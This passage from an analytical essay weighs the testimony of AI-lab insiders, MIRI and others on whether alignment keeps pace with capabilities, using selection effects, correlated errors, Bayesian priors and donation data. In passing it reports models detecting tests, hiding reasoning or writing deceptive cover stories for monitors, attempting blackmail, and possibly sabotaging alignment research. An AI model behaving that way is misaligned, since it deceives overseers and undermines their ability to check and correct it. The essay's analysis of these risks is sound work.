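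It is less clear how much his access adds to his verdict on pace. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what would happen next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". That is a reasonable argument about competition, but an outsider who had never seen an unreleased model could make it just as well. His access matters more when he describes what the models do. He said it was "just a daily fact" of the work that models know when researchers are testing them. If they do, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, which bears directly on whether alignment methods are working.

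People have suggested other motives, including publicity. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. But he could hardly have expected that many, and somebody who thinks the public is in danger would also want a large audience. A desire for publicity might explain why he chose a phrase as dramatic as "gambling with our lives", but it doesn't explain the resignation very well, because an employee can also get attention by criticising the company from inside, as two of his colleagues did the same week.

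Another possible motive is the prospect of a new job. *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Coxon was sincere but predicts that he will most likely have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. If quitting in alarm is a good way to get hired, the financial sacrifice is smaller than the value of the lost shares. According to The Next Web, Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. Listeners can check whether he does, although they could disagree about whether a job at a safety nonprofit would count as staying.

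A leaver's new venture is a bigger concern when it is a competing lab. Someone raising money for a company that promises to develop AI more safely has a direct interest in people believing that existing companies do this badly. Listeners should discount that person's verdict on their old employer, but not by much if it concerns a problem the new company would also face.

### How staying selects opinions

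A listener can't fix these problems by trusting only the people who stay. They stay for the pay, because they believe in the company's mission, or because they can live with more risk than the people who leave. Suppose that half of the 400 alarmed researchers at the imaginary company quietly leave, along with a tenth of the 600 calm ones. The alarmed would then make up 27% of the remaining researchers, down from 40%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

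The State of AI suggests that Anthropic should expect an occasional resignation like Coxon's, because it goes out of its way to hire people who worry about extinction. A high level of worry among Anthropic's staff may therefore reflect whom it hires as much as what they learned there. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote after Coxon's resignation that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior people do see more, so their concern could be a sign that the evidence is worrying. But they also tend to have joined earlier, and the early staff of a company founded over safety concerns probably started out more worried than later recruits.

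Who stays at an AI lab depends more on some opinions than on others. Coxon, Marks and The Next Web all describe much the same reasoning at the labs, that somebody is going to build this technology and a less careful competitor will do it if their own lab stops. Researchers who reject that argument have a reason to leave or never join, so agreement among Anthropic's staff that Anthropic should keep building is weak evidence that it should. The argument is not about whether alignment is on track, though, so people who accept it can hold any view on that, including a very gloomy one.

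### Alarm from people who did not leave

Evan Hubinger and Marks were still employed by Anthropic when they backed Coxon, so the objection to resignation statements, that only alarmed people resign, doesn't apply to them. Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that nobody can yet align AI reliably, but that researchers have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Later that month Hubinger wrote that development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Their salaries, and presumably shares, gave them a reason to believe the opposite.

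Choosing speakers by their jobs, before hearing their views, removes most of the bias that comes from choosing them for their opinions, provided the listener sticks to the rule when the answer is dull. Someone who had decided to ask the person in charge of alignment science at Anthropic would have asked Hubinger. The same rule would also have led to Leike, who is much more hopeful.

Hubinger and Marks were only two people, and they were replying to a post that was already famous. A colleague who thought alignment was going fine had little to gain from saying so that week, and could have looked complacent. The State of AI points out that most coverage left out Hubinger's caveat that the risk from current models is low and that his concern was about future systems able to improve themselves.

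*Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, an employees' letter that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed, warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out in July and later passed 1,300. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report, the organisers verified signatories' identities. The number of signatures shows that worry about the pace extends beyond a few disgruntled former employees.

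The signatories' request was fairly mild, however. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), they asked the US government to support work on tools that would make slowing down possible later, but didn't ask anyone to pause or slow down now. Someone who thought alignment had an 80% chance of being ready in time could consistently sign the letter, and Leike, who is optimistic, did sign it.

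The signatories who added comments gave widely varying reasons. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, came closest to a verdict on pace, worrying that efforts to reduce the risks "may fail to keep up with the pace of development". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. His comment is evidence about how soon the world will need good alignment methods, but it is little help in judging how good the methods are.

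Signing was also much harder for some people than for others. Anthropic endorsed the letter and Amodei signed it, so an employee there may have found refusing slightly more awkward than signing. At Meta, Huxiu reports, Mark Zuckerberg published his opposition the same day, yet the company's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed. Zhao's signature is therefore better evidence of a personal opinion than most from Anthropic.

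The total also leaves out people who saw the letter and declined to sign. The 1,300 signers would be 26% of a pool of 5,000 potential signers, but under 3% of a pool of 50,000. The letter is therefore useful as a minimum count of insiders who share the concern, but it doesn't show what most insiders think.

In the Axios report of 24 November 2026, Mills tries to describe that wider opinion, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Some made specific claims about the evidence, for example that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Multiple employees also said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

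These sources were anonymous, which rules out fame as a motive but also means readers can't check what jobs they hold, what they own or whether they have a grudge. And a reporter looking into safety fears will mostly find people who have them. Even if only 10% of the imaginary company's 1,000 researchers were alarmed, that would be 100 people, enough to supply two dozen sources. "Many employees" is the sources' impression, and they may spend most of their time with colleagues who agree with them.

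The report is more persuasive where its sources disagree, because people pushing a shared message would probably have agreed on it. Some insiders believe the control problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. They seem to agree that the safeguards aren't good enough for the strongest models now, which is a weaker claim than saying alignment will be too late. The companies' replies didn't contradict this shared view. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

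Together, these statements make it much harder to explain insiders' alarm by saying that alarmed people quit. They come from junior and senior staff, named and unnamed, at several companies. But these people all chose to speak, sign or answer a reporter, and worried people had more reason to do so.

### How many separate opinions there are

Even if every signatory meant to give a verdict on pace, their 1,300 signatures would be weaker evidence than 1,300 independent opinions, because people who read the same test results and essays and talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes.

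Statistics has a standard way of allowing for this. Suppose n people each estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², which measures how far off they typically are, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. If r is 0 their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1 they always make the same error. The variance of the group's average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

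If the errors were unrelated, the average of m people would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 people with r = 0.5, this is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. For 1,300 people it is 1,300 / 650.5, or about 2.

| Correlation between errors | 20 voices count as | 1,300 voices count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,300 |
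| 0.01 | 16.8 | 93 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A group of any size counts as at most 1/r people. At r = 0.5, the signatories after the first 20 add almost nothing, whereas one equally skilled outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add a whole extra opinion. Someone who has already heard from several Anthropic researchers would therefore learn more from a competent person with a different background than from more signatures.

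The formula is only a rough guide here, since it applies to the average of numerical estimates from equally skilled people, and most verdicts on pace don't include a number. Nobody has measured r for AI researchers, and it would be hard to do. Measuring it means finding out whether they would be wrong together, and how often they agree isn't enough to show that, because people who are all correct also agree.

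Karpf thinks they would. He accepts that the insiders are sincere but argues that their sincerity is no reason for anyone else to believe them. He says that almost everyone in the AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement that is devoted to clearer thinking and has had Yudkowsky as a leading figure. He writes that its members' jobs, fortunes and romantic lives are all tied to the movement, and that they have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He calls them ideologues and endorses a comparison with a cult.

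The name-calling adds nothing, but the underlying point about r is serious. If a researcher's friends, employer and partner all expect AI to be catastrophic, the researcher would have a lot to lose by changing their mind, and a shared mistake could go uncorrected for years. Karpf's argument also applies to people with no financial motive, so Coxon's lost shares don't rebut it.

Karpf has less support for the phrase "practically the entire". He gives no figures, and it would be surprising if most of the 1,300 signatories, who include senior staff at Google and Meta, were part of one online movement. A tight community can also form around something true. If Karpf is right about the community, its members' agreement should count as closer to one opinion than to hundreds, but it would still be evidence that alignment is behind.

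For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall asked some computer security specialists about the break-ins that were part of why Coxon spoke out. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, said they had "generally been security incidents", and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. In July, Anthropic had similarly described three break-ins by its models as more a failure of operations than of alignment. After finding a fourth in September, it put more emphasis on the models' own recklessness and biased reasoning.

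Dinaburg's errors are probably less correlated with Hubinger's than Marks's are, which makes his opinion valuable. But he was answering a narrower question. He wouldn't predict the future, and he readily said that alignment looks much harder to work on than what he does. Nor did everyone in his field find the incidents ordinary. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, warned that a motivated collective of 10,000 coordinating agents would eventually "figure out a way" in. (Both companies sell security services, so they have their own reasons to describe AI as a security problem.)

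### Surveys of people who did not volunteer

A survey asks everyone on a list, including people who would never post anything. In 2022, the group AI Impacts sent a survey to about 4,300 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Nolan reports that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Most of these people didn't work on alignment, so Karpf's objection hardly applies to them. The result suggests that substantial concern about AI extends well beyond the safety community.

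Only 738 people answered, or about 17%. A larger survey in 2023 had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15%. With response rates that low, selection could bias the results again. If 20% of the researchers on a list were alarmed, and 30% of the alarmed replied but only 14% of the others did, the overall response rate would be about 17% and the alarmed would make up 35% of the replies. That is a large error, but much smaller than in the imaginary company, where the alarmed made up 100% of the public resignations.

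The surveys have two other weaknesses as evidence about pace. They sampled researchers more broadly, but few of those researchers had inside knowledge of a leading AI company. Estimates of the probability of extinction also don't show whether respondents think alignment is keeping pace. In the closest question the 2022 survey asked, 69% said society should give AI safety research more priority than it does, but someone could believe that and still expect the research to be ready in time. A better survey would anonymously ask every researcher at a leading company whether they expected adequate methods before their company needed them, and would publish the response rate with the answers.

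Interviews can go deeper with fewer people. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts on behalf of the safety research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He chose them for their variety of opinion and background, their seniority, and how easily he could find them. He calls the selection pseudo-random and warns that it may not represent the field. A response rate or percentages would mean little for a sample chosen this way. Seven of the 17 broadly accepted the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it, but McLean treats such counts as minimums because the topic didn't come up in the same way with everyone.

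McLean's results partly support Karpf. When he asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made, common answers included being too insular and not thinking independently enough, so insiders made much the same criticism as Karpf. But McLean also found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, and thought the field more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer. Members of anything like a cult would presumably have disagreed less. The interviews can't help settle whether AI is an existential risk at all, because everybody he asked already took the idea at least somewhat seriously.

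The sample also has a gap at the pessimistic end. McLean approached several people at MIRI, but none was available. Many of his interviewees criticised MIRI, so his account contains many objections to its views but very little from anyone who holds them.

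## MIRI's starting assumptions and its need for donations

MIRI, which McLean couldn't interview, has some of the bleakest views in the field. It's easy to explain these views away by saying that its leaders were nearly certain of failure before they saw the evidence, or that frightening people brings in donations.

### From building AI to stopping it

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 to 2020 it concentrated on technical research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI quotes the passage in its January 2024 strategy update.

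Its best-known verdicts came after that admission:

- In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post known as "Death with Dignity". Lawfare quotes him as writing that humanity obviously "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard", and that survival is "unattainable".
- Two months later he gave his technical reasons in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.)
- In the January 2024 update, MIRI called it "very unlikely" that the field would make progress quickly enough to prevent extinction, and put policy and communications ahead of research. By May, MIRI had made its objective a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development.
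- In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die.

Some readers took the April 2022 post for an April Fool's joke. A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that Yudkowsky meant all of it except the title and one answer near the end.

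Not everyone at MIRI agrees with its leaders. Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all until they have found ways to make themselves more intelligent. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote to the 2024 update because she thought MIRI could contribute most in the longer run through research. In a small survey around 2021, five MIRI researchers gave probabilities of a very bad outcome from 66% to 98%. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects MIRI's tax filings, lists Evan Hubinger as an employee from 2020 to 2022.

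### Two assumptions

MIRI's verdicts depend heavily on the assumption that methods which work on weak AI systems will fail on far stronger ones. Yudkowsky points out that developers can't train a dangerous system by letting it kill people and then correcting it, so they have to train it while it is too weak to do much harm and hope that the results carry over once it is stronger. He says they might not, because some problems may not appear until a system is very capable, and others may come back after a first fix. A weak system also never has a real opportunity to kill its programmers and replace them, so nobody can observe what it would do if it had one.

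He also roughly estimates how many problems are still hidden. One alignment problem is a model that behaves well on the surface in order to deceive the people training it, and researchers have already seen models deceive people in tests. If we know nothing else, he suggests, we might guess that this problem is about average in how early it appears, which would mean around half of the problems of superintelligence are still to come. The estimate is very loose, because a single problem could just as easily be one of the first to appear or one of the last.

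The other assumption is that people get no second attempt after the first serious failure, because a misaligned system capable enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky thinks "practically all of the real lethality" comes from this. He expects that people would work out how to align AI if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He doesn't demand perfection either, and says he would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

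MIRI's conclusion depends on both assumptions. If methods tended to break on stronger systems but people could recover and try again, alignment might be late and expensive without being fatal. If there were only one chance but methods carried over reliably to stronger systems, good results on today's models would be very reassuring. Garriga-Alonso rejects both assumptions, since he thinks developers can fail many times and use each aligned model to help align the next. Hubinger agrees with MIRI that there may be only one chance, but his reason is the risk of sabotage. He doesn't expect a single new model to be able to take over the world.

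### How a prior drives a verdict

Suppose researchers get a result that is five times as likely if alignment is keeping pace as if it is falling behind. A reader who started out 50% confident that alignment was keeping pace had odds of 1 to 1, which become 5 to 1, or 83%. Another reader started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, which become 5 to 99, or about 5%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the second still thinks alignment is almost certainly falling behind.

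| Independent results of this strength | Reader who started at 50% | Reader who started at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 83% | 5% |
| 2 | 96% | 20% |
| 3 | 99% | 56% |

The second reader needs three such results before thinking that alignment is more likely than not to be keeping pace.

Until then, we can learn very little about the evidence from their verdict. Suppose the result has a probability of 0.5 if alignment is keeping pace and 0.1 if it isn't. The first reader will say "on track" if they see it and "behind" if they don't, since its absence lowers their probability that alignment is keeping pace from 50% to 36%. This reader's "on track" therefore multiplies the odds that alignment is keeping pace by 5, and their "behind" multiplies the odds that it isn't by 1.8. The second reader says "behind" in both cases, so their verdict doesn't change the odds. Asking the second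 reader how much their probability changed would be more useful, because a rise from 1% to 5% is evidence of the same result as a rise from 50% to 83%.

Soares seems to have been very pessimistic from the start. In 2014, years before ChatGPT, he reportedly put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5%. His estimate of humanity's chances later rose above 10% for a while, after he was impressed by the cooperation between important people in the field at a conference. It fell again as the politics got worse and he decided that those people were less capable than he had thought. He could clearly change his mind, but he did so here because of people and politics, not because of how well alignment methods worked.

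MIRI's low prior isn't necessarily a prejudice, because MIRI has arguments for its pessimism. If they are sound, 1% may be about right. But other people who know the arguments well find them much less decisive. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* notes that MIRI's leaders put the chance of doom far higher than Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano do, although both are long-standing alignment researchers who have grappled with the strongest arguments. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's case for putting it above 98%. Extreme starting points may be a common mistake in both directions. *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* warns that people are "way too eager to classify problems as either 'easy' or 'impossible'".

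Even a very low prior on survival can't fully explain why MIRI has stayed so pessimistic. In January 2026, according to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Taking the middle of each range, his odds fell by a factor of about 12, though he may have had reasons besides how models behave. Someone who gave the same evidence the same weight would have dropped from 95% to about 62%, or from 98% to about 81%. They would still be very worried, but the change would be noticeable. MIRI's leaders have announced no such change, so they presumably also think the evidence is much weaker than he does.

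### What would change MIRI's mind

MIRI responds to good news about current models by saying that success on those models was never the test. On Yudkowsky's first assumption, a weak model would probably behave well whether or not the same methods would work on a superintelligence, so its good behaviour is little evidence either way (a likelihood ratio close to 1). He published this in June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT came out, so he can't have made it up afterwards to explain why chatbots were behaving so well.

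The same reasoning should apply to bad behaviour. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists AIs that have called themselves MechaHitler or tried blackmail in laboratory tests, and describes humanity's response to these "warning signs" as a collective shrug. Seeing such behaviour is a reason to worry more only if not seeing it would have been a reason to worry less. But the two effects needn't be the same size. Suppose researchers would catch such misbehaviour with probability 0.95 if current methods are going to fail on a superintelligence, and 0.8 if they are going to work. Catching it multiplies the odds of failure by only about 1.2, but never catching it would have divided those odds by 4. So MIRI can treat the misbehaviour as a mild warning, provided it accepts that clean results would have been good news.

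Models misbehaved in 2025, and Anthropic then trained most of the misbehavior away. Leike finds this encouraging. Yudkowsky has a reason to be less impressed, because he had already written that problems might return after a first fix.

*AGI Ruin* comes fairly close to naming something that would make MIRI more hopeful. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could learn something by creating the problems of superintelligence early, in weaker models. For this to work, they would need to foresee all the problems, produce them, and find solutions that still work on superintelligence. He says this sounds "possibly kinda hard". Nobody could confirm in advance that it had worked, either, because they couldn't be sure they had foreseen every problem until the dangerous system was running.

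A commenter on the 2024 strategy update also worried that MIRI would lose credibility if alignment appeared to most people to make progress over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real. Another replied that if MIRI turned out to be wrong about the difficulty, people should trust it less on other subjects and trust whichever organisations had been right more. A MIRI employee agreed, and had drafted almost the same reply. That ready agreement is to MIRI's credit, but the exchange didn't settle how anyone would recognise real progress. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book more broadly for depending on parables and vague theoretical arguments. Mechanize is an AI company, so it has an interest in people being less afraid.

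MIRI's views have changed since 2022, but mostly on questions other than whether technical work would be ready in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made them think someone could build a dangerous system sooner. The public and policymakers were also more receptive than MIRI had expected, which gave it some hope that governments might act. Yudkowsky called survival unattainable in 2022, but in 2025 he and Soares wrote that "the situation is not hopeless", because people could still choose not to build superintelligence. MIRI said in 2024 that it had become less hopeful about technical work being ready in time.

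Some of that pessimism does come from MIRI's own failed attempt to solve the problem. A commenter on the 2024 update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Suppose a group like that would have had a 20% chance of success if alignment were solvable in time, and no chance if it weren't. Their failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which would lower a listener's probability that alignment is solvable in time from 50% to 44%. Another commenter, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, recalled that it used to be overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly, and suspected that it was now overconfident about how hard the problem was.

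### Did the bleak statements bring in money?

If MIRI were frightening people to raise money, one would expect its bleakest statements to come shortly before its appeals, and donations to rise afterwards. ProPublica's figures and MIRI's own fundraising posts make this fairly easy to check:

| Year | What MIRI's leaders said | Donations | Fundraiser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | $4.5 million | Yes |
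| 2020 | Research push "largely failed" (December) | $7.6 million | No |
| 2021 | | $25.8 million | No |
| 2022 | "Death with Dignity" and *AGI Ruin* | $1.6 million | No |
| 2023 | Yudkowsky's call in TIME to shut AI development down | $1.2 million | No |
| 2024 | Progress in time "very unlikely" (January) | $0.6 million | Planned, then dropped |
| 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September) | $3.4 million from the appeal, including matching | Yes, in December |

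A need for donations doesn't explain the 2022 statements well. MIRI began that year with net assets of $29.6 million, enough for more than four years at its 2021 rate of spending, and it didn't hold another fundraiser until December 2025.

MIRI didn't run the fundraiser it had planned for 2024, which would be odd if it were spreading alarm for the sake of donations. It had told newsletter readers about the plan in April, three months after the strategy update, and that timing can look suspicious. But at the end of the year, MIRI explained that it hadn't run the fundraiser because it had just over two years of reserves. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its tax return for 2024, puts that year's fundraising costs at $22,430, or about 0.3% of its spending.

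The book fits the theory better. Less than three months after it came out, MIRI (2025) opened an appeal for $6 million that quoted the book's central claim in full. The appeal raised $1.8 million from individual donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) calls this MIRI's largest fundraiser ever, although it reached only 57% of the target. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. The book itself cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it brought in.

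It is much harder to tell whether bleakness raises or lowers donations in general. Donations to MIRI fell by 94% between 2021 and 2022, and the 2024 total was the lowest of any year from 2010 onwards. "Death with Dignity" could have driven donors away, but MIRI also wasn't asking for money, and donors could see from its reserves that other charities needed it more. MIRI says that donors with cryptocurrency wealth have given generously in boom years, and 2021 was one. The donations that followed the book are no easier to interpret, because MIRI was holding its first fundraiser in six years and the book was a bestseller, which might have raised as much if it had been cheerful.

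The figures are also mixed on whether MIRI lost donations by calling its own research insufficient. Donations more than tripled in the year after Soares admitted that the research push had largely failed, but halved in the year MIRI moved its priority from research to policy and communications. The December 2025 appeal is a somewhat better test, because MIRI went into it without knowing how many past funders would support the new work. About 155 returning donors gave roughly $1.1 million, or 62% of the money from individuals, and about 195 new donors gave the rest. The returning donors alone gave more that month than MIRI had received in all of 2024. Many past supporters evidently didn't mind the change, but the figures can't show how many others stopped giving because of it.

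### Pleasing donors and being their choice

An organisation may say what its donors believe because it writes to please them, or because they looked for one that already agreed with them.

If MIRI wrote to please donors, its message should have changed as donations rose and fell. Donations in 2021 were 43 times as high as in 2024. Lawfare's reviewer found that Yudkowsky's pessimism had stayed stable since 2022, even though donations fell in both 2023 and 2024. It would be strange to keep repeating a message for money while donations were falling, especially if a more hopeful one had raised more before.

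Other evidence also suggests that donors choose MIRI because they agree with it. MIRI thanks Blake Borgeson and Edwin Evans, both listed as unpaid board members in the 2024 filing, for giving around $5,000 or more. It probably didn't need a frightening book to persuade its own board members. Agreement probably also matters more when donors can't inspect the work, because they have to rely largely on whether MIRI's outlook seems right. A reader commenting on MIRI's 2025 appeal asked for a concrete list of its outputs and budgets over several years, because the reader believed it had kept most of its work private for fear that publishing would be dangerous.

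This kind of selection doesn't make anyone at MIRI less sincere, but it affects which opinions become prominent. As long as some rich people fear extinction, they will probably fund an institute that warns about it, whether or not alignment is on track. The existence of a well-funded pessimistic institute is therefore very weak evidence that alignment is behind. (The same goes for well-funded optimists.)

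Yudkowsky has a substantial personal stake in MIRI carrying on. According to ProPublica, his pay rose from $188,233 in 2022 to $599,970 in 2024, slightly more than MIRI received in donations that year. The increase can't explain why he came to believe that alignment would fail, because he published *AGI Ruin* before it. The higher pay might make it harder for him to change his mind now, but his reputation probably matters more. He co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and would find it embarrassing to announce that alignment was going well.

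MIRI's political aims also favor pessimism. The employee who discussed credibility under the 2024 update also wrote that, without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". MIRI lost hope in technical work before it took up policy, so the campaign didn't cause the pessimism. But people campaigning for a shutdown have less reason to look for signs that it is unnecessary.

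The financial incentive has also become stronger. In 2022 MIRI had no recent experience of a stark public warning bringing in money. Since then it has received more than $16 million within a few months of one, which by its own account roughly tripled its reserves. So what MIRI publishes from 2026 onwards deserves a bit more suspicion of financial motives than what it published in 2022. This changes the weight of its verdict very little, because someone with a prior as low as its leaders seem to have would probably say "behind" without any financial incentive.

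### The most convenient verdict

If fundraising is a reason to distrust MIRI, it is also a reason to be careful with everyone else who needs donations. The most convenient verdict for anyone raising money for alignment research is that alignment is behind schedule but more money could make a real difference. Donors would have little reason to fund the research if they thought the problem was already solved or hopeless.

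MIRI used to hold that position itself. In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, Soares (2015) wrote that it was "a critical moment in the field of AI" and asked for money to work on technical obstacles to building beneficial AI. Donations rose from $1.6 million in 2015 to $5.8 million in 2017. The message probably doesn't explain all of that increase, but MIRI's fundraising went a good deal better in those years than in 2022–2024, when it was telling people that technical work would almost certainly be too late.

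Other organisations need donors to believe slightly different things. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, depends on donors thinking that AI could be dangerous and that measuring it would help. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, 99.7% of it from contributions. That is about 23 times what MIRI received that year.

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million for work on AI-enabled coups and newer subjects such as space governance. Few people would fund research on space governance if they were sure everyone was about to die, so Forethought benefits when donors believe that the arrival of superintelligence is dangerous but survivable. Forethought also told donors that funding "could be unusually helpful at the moment", while MIRI said that the next few years might be an especially important window.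 Both may well be right, but charities have a strong incentive in most years to believe that the present is unusually important.

A convenient verdict can still be true, and an honest researcher with mixed evidence would probably say something like "unsolved but tractable." People who think a problem is hopeless or already solved also tend not to take jobs working on it, so alignment researchers may agree that the problem is tractable partly because of who enters the field. Suppose a research group would give this verdict 95% of the time if alignment were tractable and 80% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so a listener who thought alignment was 50% likely to be tractable would move to 54%. As with the company leader who hides bad news, a departure from the usual line would be more informative. If the group said "not tractable" in all the remaining cases,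 hearing that would multiply the listener's odds against tractability by 4.

MIRI made such a departure when it gave up on its main line of research and later put policy first. Garriga-Alonso made one in the other direction when he quit his safety job. Dalrymple's lower estimate may not have been very convenient either, if his programme depends on people thinking the danger is large. None of them gave the verdict that best suits someone raising money for alignment research, which makes it easier to believe they meant what they said. But MIRI thinks technical work will almost certainly come too late and Garriga-Alonso thinks current strategies will be enough, so at least one of them is wrong.

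## Which claims can be checked, and when

Waiting could show which verdict is wrong, but only if the verdicts make claims that events can contradict. People can check some claims about alignment today and others on a known date. Some claims depend on a condition that may never occur, and for a few there may be nobody left to check.

Evan Hubinger's three-sentence reply to Jacob Coxon's resignation contained more than one kind of claim. His statement that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), is about the present. Anthropic could settle it by publishing whatever it has and letting other researchers judge whether it amounts to a plan. Claims like this can still be hard to agree on, as Leike's and Greenblatt's different impressions of Opus 4.5 showed, but people don't have to wait years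 to check them.

A dated forecast, such as a company's target for its next system, can be checked when the date arrives, as long as somebody judges whether the thing happened. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade also has a date, but it concerns a final outcome, and nobody would be left to record an extinction. The claim that alignment will be ready in time also concerns a final outcome, and it has no date because nobody knows when alignment will be needed.

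MIRI's central claim is that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. Only building one would test this. If governments ban superintelligence, as MIRI hopes, the claim will stay untested while the ban lasts. If a company instead built one in 2035 and everyone survived, MIRI could reply that its claim didn't apply because the techniques were no longer much like those of 2025. It might be right, so it would help to agree now on which changes would count.

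### Three claims in place of one

"Alignment is not on track", the phrase from Clark's newsletter, names no event and no date. Since a verdict on pace compares the state of the methods with a deadline, a checkable version needs a claim about each and a third that puts them together. One possible version is:

| Part of the verdict | Checkable claim | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Before the end of 2027, METR will secretly have a model sabotage some alignment research, and expert reviewers at Anthropic will miss at least a tenth of it. | METR |
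| Deadline | By 31 March 2028, AI at OpenAI or Anthropic will complete, without help, at least half of the research tasks that would take a person a week. | METR, working inside the companies |
| The two together | On 31 March 2028, at least one of the two companies will be relying on AI research that no person has checked, without having passed the sabotage test. | Three people: one chosen by Hubinger, one by Leike, and one by the first two |

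The first claim addresses Hubinger and Leike's disagreement over whether people can trust an AI researcher because they can read its work. METR is a plausible judge because Amodei gives it as an example of the evaluators he wants inside every leading company. But METR depends on donors who think AI could be dangerous, which is a reason to have someone else judge the last claim.

The thresholds are arbitrary, but people can argue about them before they know the result, when it is harder to tell who would benefit from a given threshold.

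The three claims lose some of the verdict's original meaning. All three could turn out false and alignment could still fail on a superintelligence, which would presumably be much better at sabotage than anything METR could set up. The results would therefore be evidence about the verdict but couldn't replace it. For example, reviewers might have a 0.8 probability of missing a tenth of the sabotage if alignment is behind, and 0.4 if it isn't. A listener who was 50% confident that alignment is behind would then move to 67% if reviewers miss that much, and to 25% if they don't.

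### Dated claims already made

Five public statements already have a date of some sort. Amodei's is in his September essay, and OpenAI's is in *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month. The other three are in posts that Axios quoted.

| Speaker | Exact words | Due | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet" | March to September 2027 | Capability |
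| OpenAI | "creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | March 2028 | Capability |
| Samuel Marks, on extinction or something similarly bad | "This could happen in the next few years" | Unclear | Alignment and capability |
| Coxon, on what AI developers believe | "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" | End of 2029 or 2030 | What developers believe about both |
| Hubinger, on AI killing all humans | "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" | September 2036 | Alignment and capability |

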